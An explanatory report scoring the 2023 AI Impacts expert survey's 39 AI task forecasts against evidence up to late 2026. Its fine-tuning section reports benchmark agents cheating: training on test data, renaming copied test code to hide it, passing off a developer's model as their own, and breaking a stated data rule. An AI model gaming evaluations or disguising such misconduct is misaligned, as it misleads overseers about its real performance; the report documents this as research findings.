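# The 39 AI task forecasts in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and how they have turned out

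## The 39 tasks, the predicted dates and what counts as meeting a task

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a series of surveys in which AI researchers forecast what AI systems will be able to do and when. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The October 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who reported the results in the journal article *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, believe this round was the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

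Some of the questions were very broad, such as when machines will outperform people at every task. The combined answer to that one was 2047, and nobody can check it for a long time. Thirty-nine other questions each concerned a single task, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee, writing a history essay that earns a high grade, or solving a mathematics problem that has gone unsolved for decades. Respondents put many of these within five or ten years, so by December 2026 there is evidence to check the forecasts against. Checking them fairly takes care because each date depends on how the question was asked, how the date was calculated and how the task was worded.

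### Who answered, and what they answered

Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. The response rate was 15%. According to AI Impacts' web page on the round, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2,778 respondents include everyone who answered at least one question, and 95% of them reached the end. Respondents could claim $50 for a questionnaire expected to take about 16 minutes. A pilot had shown that offering payment substantially raised the response rate.

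The 85% of invited researchers who did not respond may think differently from those who did. Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate. Most of the traits compared had no significant link with forecasts of human-level AI. The invitation also kept the topic vague to avoid attracting people with a cause, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such AI would arrive. The sample could still be skewed, but this evidence makes a large skew less likely.

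The 2022 survey had covered only NeurIPS and ICML, so Grace and colleagues checked whether researchers who had published at those two conferences predicted different dates from the other respondents. The gap was under 0.6 years on 30 of the 32 tasks compared, but it was 1.3 years for telephone banking and 4.5 years for beating professional testers at all Atari games. The predicted date for a single task is therefore reliable to within about half a year at best, and the Atari date is much less reliable.

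Each respondent got four of the 39 tasks, so each task went to roughly 285 people. Excluding skipped and unusable answers, there were about 250 estimates per task. The predicted dates for any two tasks therefore come mostly from different people. Thirty-two of the tasks come from the earlier surveys, and Grace and colleagues kept them whether or not they thought AI had already managed them. The other seven, new in 2023, are wiring a house, building a payment site, fine-tuning a language model, patching a security flaw, replicating a machine-learning paper, writing one, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

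For each task, respondents estimated when it would be "feasible", which means that one of the labs with the most resources could, within a year, build a system that does it. They were to disregard whether any lab would choose to, so the dates don't predict when products will be released or adopted, or even whether anyone will try to build them. A laundry-folding robot could make laundry folding feasible even if it were very expensive and no shop would buy it.

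The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of two question wordings, which it used throughout. In the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents estimated how many years it would be until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years wording, they estimated how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The fixed-years wording tends to produce later forecasts, although the two should logically produce the same ones.

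### From three numbers to a date

Either way, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A typical fixed-probabilities answer might be a 10% chance in 2 years, 50% in 5 and 90% in 15. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the three points to get a probability for every year between and beyond them.

The gamma is a standard family of curves for waiting times. It begins at zero, has no upper limit, and has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. Its density at *t* years is

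f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The area under the density up to *t*, written F(t), is the probability that the task is feasible within *t* years. Fitting the curve means searching for the *k* and *θ* that make the sum of the three squared gaps, (p − F(t))², as small as possible, where p is the probability that the respondent attached to year *t*.

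A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can go through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, examined how badly this distorts people's answers. The middling fits were acceptable. In the worst fits, the curve matched two points but missed the third by a wide margin, and the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecasts for human-level AI hardly changed. The predicted dates for the tasks depend on the 50% level, so the choice of curve is probably not a serious problem for them either.

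The curves are less reliable for the near future. Half of the respondents saw the fixed-years wording, which first asks about ten years out, in 2033. They gave no probabilities for earlier years, so their curves' values for 2026 or 2028 come from the shape of the gamma distribution. For example, if a hypothetical respondent gives a task an 80% chance within ten years and 96% within twenty, a gamma curve of shape 1 fits both answers and reaches 50% after 4.3 years. If the twenty-year answer were 98% instead, a curve of about shape 2 would fit better and would reach 50% after 5.6 years, more than a year later.

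The last step is to average the curves. For each future year, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), takes the mean of the probabilities on all the respondents' curves for a task, giving the two wordings equal weight. The predicted date is the year in which this combined forecast reaches 50%.

Suppose, for example, that three people forecast one task, and that their curves have medians of 2, 5 and 30 years and all have shape 1, which makes them exponential. A curve with a median of *m* years is then F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

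| Years after the survey | Median 2 | Median 5 | Median 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 13% | 2% | 15% |
| 3 | 65% | 34% | 7% | 35% |
| 5.5 | 85% | 53% | 12% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 75% | 21% | 64% |
| 30 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% |

The average reaches 50% at about 5.5 years. The sceptic has much less effect on this date than on the mean of the three medians, which would have been more than 12 years. If the sceptic answered "never", the date would move only to about 6.6 years. Some respondents did answer "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues entered those answers as 100 million years. They found that the size of the number made no difference.

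The sceptic strongly affects the average at later dates. In the example, the average takes about 52 years to reach 90%, while the middle person's curve takes under 17. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real answers on human-level AI and on four occupations, where the median of the curves starts below the mean and later overtakes it. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement, and called the mean a reasonable option. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few enormous answers would dominate the result.

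A predicted date also need not match anyone's own forecast. In the example, the three people give the task chances of 85%, 53% and 12% at 5.5 years. Survey respondents can disagree just as much about a task with a predicted date of 2028, and the date alone doesn't show it.

### The predicted dates

The two versions of the paper and a blog post give dates for ten tasks. The preprint by Grace and colleagues lists six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, with waits of 12 to 27 years. Just before the list, the preprint gives the number of these tasks as four, but the journal version gives it as six. The preprint's abstract places three more tasks within reach by 2028: the payment site, the imitation of a popular musician, and fine-tuning. In the blog post, AI Impacts gave a date of about 2030 for bestselling fiction.

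The other 29 dates in the table, marked ≈, are approximate. They are inferred from the order of tasks in a chart in the journal version, which appears to run from earliest to latest. The six long-range tasks are in order of their stated waiting times, which supports that reading. Fine-tuning comes eighteenth, so the seventeen tasks before it should also fall in 2028 or earlier. The tasks between fine-tuning and bestselling fiction should fall between about 2028 and 2030, and the remaining tasks within the ten-year limit should fall between 2030 and 2033.

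| Order | Task | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write clean Python code for a simple algorithm, such as a sorting routine, from a specification and examples | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 2 | Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade and gets past plagiarism detectors | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 3 | Play new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best human players | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
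| 4 | Answer any easily searchable factoid question better than an expert with web access | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 5 | Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 6 | Read a text aloud so that an expert listener cannot tell the recording from a voice actor's | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 7 | Transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy room as well as a typical person | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
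| 8 | Answer any easily searchable open-ended factual question better than an expert with web access | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 9 | Translate most kinds of text in most popular languages about as well as a fluent person without translation skills | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 10 | Group pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes after training on entirely different classes | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 11 | Produce a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a particular artist's new work | by 2028 |
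| 12 | Give good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 13 | Beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II at least half the time, from video of the screen | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 14 | Build a website that handles payments, from specifications, with no further human input | by 2028 |
| 15 | Provide telephone banking as well as human operators, unusual requests included | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
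| 16 | Translate speech in a new language, learnt only from subtitled films in that language | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 17 | Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | ≈ 2028 or earlier |
| 18 | Download an open-source language model and fine-tune it to do better on a chosen benchmark, with no further human input | by 2028 |
| 19 | Turn a short video of a scene into a 3D model and a realistic video from a very different angle | ≈ 2028–2030 |
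| 20 | Compose a song, as finished audio, good enough for the US Top 40 | ≈ 2028–2030 |
| 21 | Recognise an object in real scenes after one labelled picture, as well as a typical person | ≈ 2028–2030 |
| 22 | Outperform professional testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge | ≈ 2028–2030 |
| 23 | Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training, with no hint about the form of the solution | ≈ 2028–2030 |
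| 24 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | ≈ 2028–2030 |
| 25 | Play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of play | ≈ 2028–2030 |
| 26 | Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | about 2030 |
| 27 | Translate a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document as well as a team of experts | ≈ 2030–2033 |
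| 28 | Explain a machine's moves, in any game that machines play well, to a layperson's satisfaction | ≈ 2030–2033 |
| 29 | Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions with non-specialised robot hardware | ≈ 2030–2033 |
| 30 | Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | ≈ 2030–2033 |
| 31 | Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | ≈ 2030–2033 |
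| 32 | Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | ≈ 2030–2033 |
| 33 | Discover and repair a security hole in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use, with no further human input | ≈ 2030–2033 |
| 34 | Explore a virtual world and write down the differential equations that govern it | 2035 (12 years) |
| 35 | Replicate a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, with no further human input | 2035 (12 years) |
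| 36 | Install the electrical wiring in a new house, with no further human input | 2040 (17 years) |
| 37 | Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper fit for a leading conference, with no further human input | 2042 (19 years) |
| 38 | Routinely and autonomously find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 (22 years) |
| 39 | Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics from a given list, with no further human input | 2050 (27 years) |

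The first band has no earliest date. Some of its tasks, such as writing simple Python code, may well have predicted dates before December 2026, but the chart's order alone doesn't show which. The imprecision hardly matters for tasks with dates after 2030, because a lab that did one of them by 2026 was early whatever the exact predicted date.

### What counts as meeting a task

Feasibility is hard to check because it concerns what a lab could do, whether or not any lab has done it. If a lab does the task in public, the task is feasible. If no lab does, the task may be infeasible, nobody may have tried it, or a company may have done it without announcing it. Levermore (2023) counted only public achievements when scoring the 2016 forecasts, and warned that the total was probably too low as a result. The alternative is to guess what the best labs could do privately, but the score would then depend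 on the grader's own opinion of AI.

The definition also allows a lab up to a year of work, so a task that a lab demonstrates in June 2026 was arguably feasible by about June 2025. The date of a demonstration is therefore the latest date at which the task could have become feasible. The true date may be up to a year earlier, or more if the lab was slow to start. Levermore accounted for this when scoring the 2016 survey in February 2023, six and a half years after it was run, by comparing the results with what respondents had expected within five and a half years. By the same reasoning, a demonstration in December 2026 is evidence about what was feasible in December 2025, a little over two years after the 2023 survey.

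Four verdicts cover the cases:

- **Met**: a public demonstration satisfies every condition in the task's wording.
- **Disputed**: the task is met on a loose reading, but one condition fails or nobody has tested it.
- **Not met**: people have tried systems on the task, or on something close to it, and the systems fall short.
- **Untested**: no public attempt comes close enough to the task to judge it.

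"Not met" is a weaker finding than "met", since a better-funded attempt might have succeeded. "Untested" does not imply failure, because some of the tasks have conditions that no company has much commercial reason to satisfy, such as learning Go from about as many games as a human plays.

A task is met when AI satisfies the full description that respondents read, not the short label in the charts. For example, the last task in the table is labelled "Millennium Prize", after a set of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar award, but its full description also accepts long-standing problems from similar lists. A grader who used only the label would apply too strict a standard.

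Many of the likely disputes are over a few phrases. All seven tasks that were new in 2023 must be done with no more human input after the initial instructions, and the theorem-proving task includes the word "autonomously". People can work on the system beforehand, because the definition of feasible gives the lab a year to build it, and they can check the finished result. But a researcher who suggests the key idea halfway through, or rescues a run that has got stuck, has supplied input, so the verdict can be no better than disputed. It is unclear whether a person can pick the best of a hundred attempts by hand.

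Some tasks are worded with "any" or "all", but nobody can test a robot on every LEGO set or a search tool on every factoid. The sensible standard is success on a broad test that includes hard cases, with no known class of failures. Building three simple LEGO sets would not be enough. "All Atari games" is stricter in one respect, because the list is finite and failing at a single game means failing the task.

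The level of human performance that AI must reach varies widely between tasks. Angry Birds, StarCraft II, Go, the Putnam and the 5 km race require AI to match or beat the best people in the world, so a program that beats only strong amateurs at StarCraft has not met the task. The laundry task requires AI only to match the median shop employee, and several other tasks require only the level of a novice or a typical person.

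Other tasks limit what the system may learn from, and headlines about a win tend to omit such limits. The clearest example is the Go task, whose description contrasts the 50,000 or so games that the champion Lee Sedol has probably played in his lifetime with the hundred million that DeepMind's AlphaGo probably played against itself. AI could already play Go at a superhuman level before 2023. The task was to learn to do so from about two thousand times fewer games than AlphaGo played.

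The tasks on songs, fiction and poker set a hypothetical standard. A song, for example, has to be good enough to reach the Top 40 but doesn't have to chart. This makes the tasks easier to meet in principle but harder to judge, because chart position also depends on fame and marketing.

Deciding whether a task has been met takes judgement, even when the rules are fixed. Levermore decided that 10 of the 32 tasks from 2016 had been met by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the same forecasts, reached the same verdict on every task except the history essay, which Levermore had marked as not yet achieved. However, Alexander's tables are inconsistent on two tasks. The first dates transcription to 2022 and the new-angle video to 2021, but a later one shows both as still to come.

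## Writing software and repairing security flaws

AI has completed two of the four software tasks: writing simple Python code, and finding and patching a security flaw in widely used open-source software. The forecast date for the security task, between about 2030 and 2033, was far too late. Whether AI has completed the other two tasks, building a payment site and learning to sort long lists, is disputed because of one condition in each task's wording.

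### Simple Python code

The task is to write concise, efficient and readable Python for simple algorithms such as quicksort. The system gets only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work on particular lists. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then does the same to each of the two groups. Given the list 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, it might pick 5, split the rest into 2, 1 and 8, 9, and then sort those two short lists. A good answer takes seven lines:

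```python
def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) < 2:
        return items
    pivot, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in rest if x >= pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

GPT-4, which OpenAI released seven months before the survey, could already write code like this, so the verdict is **met**. The respondents' combined forecast was bound to be somewhat late, because the fitted curves begin at zero and cannot give a date in the past.

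Much harder Python tests have since become routine. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from the issue trackers of Python projects such as Django and scikit-learn. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 95% of them, according to a June 2026 leaderboard that Digital Applied (2026) reported.

Coding agents tend to write bloated code, so they could still fail the requirement to be concise. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tracks how code quality declines as agents repeatedly change a program, over 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. Under its strict scoring, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved only 16% of the checkpoints. But this bloat builds up as programs grow over many rounds of changes, and a seven-line function leaves little room for it.

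### Learning to sort longer lists

The sorting task requires a neural network to do the sorting itself, whereas in the Python task AI writes a program that an ordinary computer runs. The network trains on example lists and must then efficiently sort lists "much larger than in any training set used", without "being given the form of the solution".

A network can do well on short lists without having learnt a procedure that works at any length. Suppose it trains on lists of up to 20 numbers and puts each number in the right place 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets 98% of 20-number lists entirely right, but at the same error rate it would get only 37% of 1,000-number lists right. The error rate would probably rise on longer lists too, because the network has never had to place a number in the 500th position.

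Longer lists also take more work to sort. A good sorting procedure needs roughly n · log₂ n comparisons for n numbers, which is about 90 for a list of 20 and about 20 million for a list of a million. Comparing every pair in the longer list would take about 500 billion comparisons, so a network that did this would fail the efficiency condition. A network with a fixed number of layers may also be unable to carry out the extra steps a longer list requires.

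The description that Grace and colleagues showed respondents cites earlier research on this problem. A design called the Neural GPU had learnt to add numbers much longer than those in its training. The original Neural Turing Machines, which are networks with a separate memory, could not sort lists much longer than those they had trained on. Neural Programmer-Interpreters could, but they had trained on records of the steps in a correct sorting program. The task does not allow this, because those records contain much of the solution's form.

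Today's language models can sort a list of a million numbers by writing and running a short program, which on a loose reading is more than the task asks. However, their training text contains many sorting programs and explanations of how they work, so they too were given the form of the solution. The verdict is **disputed**. The predicted date is about 2028 to 2030, so the forecast has not failed yet. It may be hard to score even then, because ordinary sorting routines are fast and exact, and companies have little reason to train a network to replace them.

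### A website that takes payments

The payment task has more parts. Given a set of specifications and no further human input, AI must build from scratch the frontend (the pages a customer sees), the backend (the server and database behind them), and a secure connection to a payment service.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. It gave 16 models written descriptions of web applications, such as a site for reserving parking spaces, and up to five hours to build each one. The models worked alone, with a terminal, a browser, a database and, where needed, an email service and the payment service Stripe. Stripe ran in test mode, which accepts dummy cards and moves no money. Another AI agent then clicked through each finished application as a customer would. A sequence of actions, such as signing up and placing an order, passed if at least 90% of its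 steps worked.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did best, passing 62% of these sequences on average over 50 applications. The scores were much lower on applications that took payments:

| Outside services needed | Applications | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 71% | 64% | 34% |
| Email only | 4 | 55% | 46% | 23% |
| Stripe only | 2 | 13% | 25% | 11% |
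| Stripe and email | 7 | 30% | 42% | 13% |

On the nine applications with payments, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 38%. The sample is small, but the drop is large and appears in nearly all the models' results in the published breakdown. Complete successes were rare even without payments. The five best models produced applications that passed every sequence only 8.8% of the time.

The automated tester makes mistakes too. When Tran and colleagues had people repeat the tests on 18 applications, the tester model's results matched the people's on 86% of steps, while the people agreed with one another on 89% to 94%. The tester is accurate enough to show a gap as wide as the one between applications with and without payments, but not to rank models with similar scores.

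Models have improved a lot since then. On Vals AI's leaderboard of 3 December 2026, *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score of 83.5%, taking 41 minutes and costing $22 per application. The grading is also stricter now, requiring every step in a sequence to work, and scores fell for all models when Vals AI regraded applications they had already built. The real improvement since the spring is therefore probably larger than the 22-point rise in the top score. Still, no model consistently builds applications that pass every test. The top score also covers all the applications together, and the score for payment sites alone may well be lower.

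*FullStack-Agent* (2026) compared several website-building agents and found that most did far worse on the backend than on the frontend, even when explicitly told to build both. They often filled the pages with made-up data instead of connecting them to a working database. Such a site can look finished in a demonstration but be unable to record an order.

The task may be feasible even if agents succeed less than 100% of the time, because a lab could have its agents build many versions and keep the best. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) suggests how much this could help, although it covers only frontends. Each model attempted 70 problems three times. The Chinese model Kimi K3 succeeded in 57% of its attempts but solved 86% of the problems at least once. If an automated tester picked the best version, no person would have to step in.

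The remaining condition is that the site be secure, which requires a different kind of test from checking that it works. A tester can check that a site works by trying the things customers should be able to do and seeing that they succeed. Testing security means trying things customers shouldn't be able to do, such as changing the price of an order, seeing another customer's address or getting goods without paying, and checking that they fail. There are far more of these forbidden actions than permitted ones, and an ordinary customer never tries them.

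Testing whether an application works can miss security flaws, as the failures that Tran and colleagues recorded show. In applications that started properly, about 15% of failures came from rules that blocked users from doing something legitimate, most often because of a mistake in the database's access rules. The tester caught these mistakes because the rules were too strict. If the rules had instead let every user read everyone's records, every click would have worked and the application could have passed.

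Letting Stripe handle card details removes one serious risk, because the site doesn't need to store card numbers. The site still has to check who is logged in, what they owe and whether the payment went through. Tran and colleagues did not test for security flaws. Vals AI hosts some of the finished applications for visitors to try, but it does not guarantee that they are secure and asks visitors not to enter sensitive data or reuse a password.

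The verdict is **disputed**. Without help, agents can build sites that take test payments, but the most direct public test doesn't cover security. An independent security review of a payment site built by an agent alone could settle this. The task is probably feasible already, since a lab could use one agent to build the site and others to look for weaknesses in it. The predicted date is 2028 or earlier, so the forecast still has time to come true.

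### Finding and patching a security flaw

The security task asks AI to find and patch one flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, given a one-sentence description of the task and no other human input. The best evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm whose system came second, says the systems were fully automated and the rules prohibited human interaction.

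For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for them. The programs also contained real flaws that nobody had planted, and the systems found some of those too. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the totals, and CyberScoop reported how many of the real flaws the systems patched in each programming language:

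| Flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organisers | 54 of 63 | 43 |
| Real, in programs written in Java | 12 | 11 |
| Real, in programs written in C | 6 | 0 |

These are totals for all seven systems, so they overstate what any one system could do. Reports from the time of the final give lower success rates because DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70. With the corrected number, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%.

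In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found only 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. They found 22 and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one real flaw in SQLite3, a database program built into most phones and web browsers.

Patching a flaw takes a different skill from finding one, because the patch has to remove the flaw without breaking the rest of the program. In the final, the systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found and 61% of the real ones. They patched none of the six real flaws they found in C, though six is too few to say much about C in general. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* notes that three of the eleven patches for real flaws in Java came without a "proof of vulnerability", which shows that the flaw exists.

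That leaves eight real flaws that the systems both proved and patched, and the task requires only one. DARPA does not give the number of users for each program, but it describes the targets as software that underlies critical infrastructure, which would easily have 100,000 users. The teams spent a long time building their systems, which the definition of feasible allows, and nobody helped the systems once they were running. The verdict is **met**.

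More recent results from the AI companies are stronger but often measure something other than the forecast task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. Both tests measure how well a model can turn flaws into working attacks, so they give no direct evidence about repair. Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to patching, but the model starts from a description of the problem, and most of the problems are ordinary bugs. Together, these scores suggest that both halves of the task have become easier since the competition, but they don't show one system doing both without help. An audit in which people direct a model and report the flaws themselves wouldn't show this either, because the task allows no human input after the first instruction.

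The forecast for this task was about five to eight years too late. Of the 33 tasks that respondents expected within ten years, this one had the latest predicted date, between about 2030 and 2033 and probably towards the end of that range. The competition's final took place less than two years after the survey. The error is even larger under the definition of feasible, which allows a lab a year to succeed. The finalists had one year after the semifinal to improve their systems, so a lab with more money could arguably have started in August 2024 and succeeded within a year. Money was hardly an obstacle, since computing and language models for the final cost $359,000 in total, according to DARPA.

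Respondents expected the payment site at least two years before the security patch, but the patch came first. One likely reason is that a computer can check much of the work on a patch. It can run the demonstration of the flaw before and after the repair, and run the program's own tests to see whether anything else has broken. A system can therefore try many repairs and discard the bad ones without asking anyone. The systems in the final sent 1.9 million queries to language models. Proving that a new payment site is secure is harder, because no list of tests covers everything an attacker might try. The security task was also easier than it may have sounded, because the wording let the system choose any flaw in any sufficiently popular project, and large programs contain many.

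## Fine-tuning models, replicating papers and writing new ones

Three of the tasks are part of the survey respondents' own work as machine-learning researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune a language model by 2028, replicate a published study by 2035 and write a publishable paper by 2042. AI can already fine-tune a language model. Whether it can do the other two tasks is disputed, but it is much further along on both than the forecast dates suggest.

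### Fine-tuning an open model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on examples of the work it should do better. AI is given a one-sentence description and has to download an open-source language model and fine-tune it to improve its score, by any amount, on "some predetermined benchmark metric".

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) set a harder version of this task. Each AI agent received a base model, which had learnt to continue text but not to follow instructions, and had to get the highest possible score from it on one benchmark. The agent had ten hours, one H100 (a chip for training AI) and internet access, and chose its own data and methods. Pairing four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks gave 28 combinations. The rules allow no starter code or human interaction, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page.

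In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 problems that Opus tried first. Opus searched the web for training data, wrote a filter to remove HumanEval problems from it, and began training on 203,178 examples. The training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was only 38% complete. Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, found a missing configuration file and got a score of 28.7%. A final round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

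Scores have risen quickly since then. The best agent in March 2026, Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2% by November. The paper's own system, which runs the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in several roles, got 39.0%. The table compares these agents with the base models before fine-tuning and with the developers' own fine-tuned versions. All figures are percentages averaged over the four base models.

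| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
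| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' own fine-tuning raised scores less. Each weight is proportional to 1 / (developers' score − base score), so AIME counts for about 23% of the total and BFCL for under 8%. But BFCL still accounts for about a third of Opus 4.6's gain, because the base models score almost nothing on it.

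Much of the early improvement probably came from better formatting of answers. Base models often have the information to answer a question but don't give the answer in the form the grader expects, which is why they score 8.5% on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the average score rose to 18.1%. The models that Opus 4.6 trained scored below that baseline on four of the seven benchmarks, though two of the gaps were tiny. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat it on all seven, so the newer agents are probably improving more than the format of the answers.

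On BFCL, agents have even beaten the developers. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent was training only for this test, while Google was building a general assistant.

An agent can also raise its score by cheating. Rank and colleagues had an AI judge inspect the agents' code and data. The judge raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it had copied functions from the test and renamed them without changing their logic, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 included all 448 GPQA questions in its training data, repeated ten times. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it was not allowed to generate training data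 with OpenAI's models, but did so anyway about four and a half hours later.

Flagged runs received the base model's score, so cheating inflated the results only where the judge missed it, which may well have happened in some runs. But agents can evidently do this task without cheating, since the judge found no violations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 21.6%, nearly three times the base score.

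They can also do it reliably. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu et al., 2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and each completed at least one training run in all 28 combinations. However, only 108 of GPT-5.5's 522 training runs brought an improvement, compared with 98 of DeepSeek's 202. The agents were given written guidance and pre-downloaded datasets, but the definition of feasible allows a lab to prepare such things.

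Smaller models can learn the skill too. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on 324 recorded sessions in which stronger models did this kind of work. Qwen improved the base model in 11 of the 28 combinations before the training and in 26 afterwards.

The verdict is **met**. The agents' instructions were longer than one sentence, but they left the choice of method entirely to the agent. The March 2026 tests came about two years before the predicted date, and the task may have been feasible much earlier, because it doesn't require the AI system to get a good result or choose its own method. In 2023, a lab could probably have written a program that downloaded a model and trained it on a standard dataset, and an AI system would have had little to do except start the program.

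### Replicating a published study

The replication task has a much stricter standard. AI must replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference well enough to satisfy the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published results and report what they find.

The best-known test of this skill is *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI. It uses 20 papers that the ICML conference selected for special presentation in 2024. An agent reads a paper and writes code to reproduce its experiments without seeing the authors' code. The graders then run the agent's code on a fresh machine. A rubric for each paper, which the paper's authors checked, breaks the replication into small requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers. These cover whether the code is correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. An AI judge passes or fails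 each requirement, and the score is the weighted share that pass.

Partial credit makes these scores hard to interpret. Suppose a rubric gives one experiment half the marks, split equally between writing the code, running it and reproducing the results. An agent that writes perfect code for that experiment but never runs it gets a sixth of all the marks without having replicated anything. An agent could also reproduce a paper's main finding and still lose many marks on minor experiments.

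The best agent on PaperBench in April 2025, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. Eight people with machine-learning backgrounds provided a human baseline. On three of the papers, the best human attempts scored 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) limited its agents to one hour because PaperBench had found that agents improved little after that.

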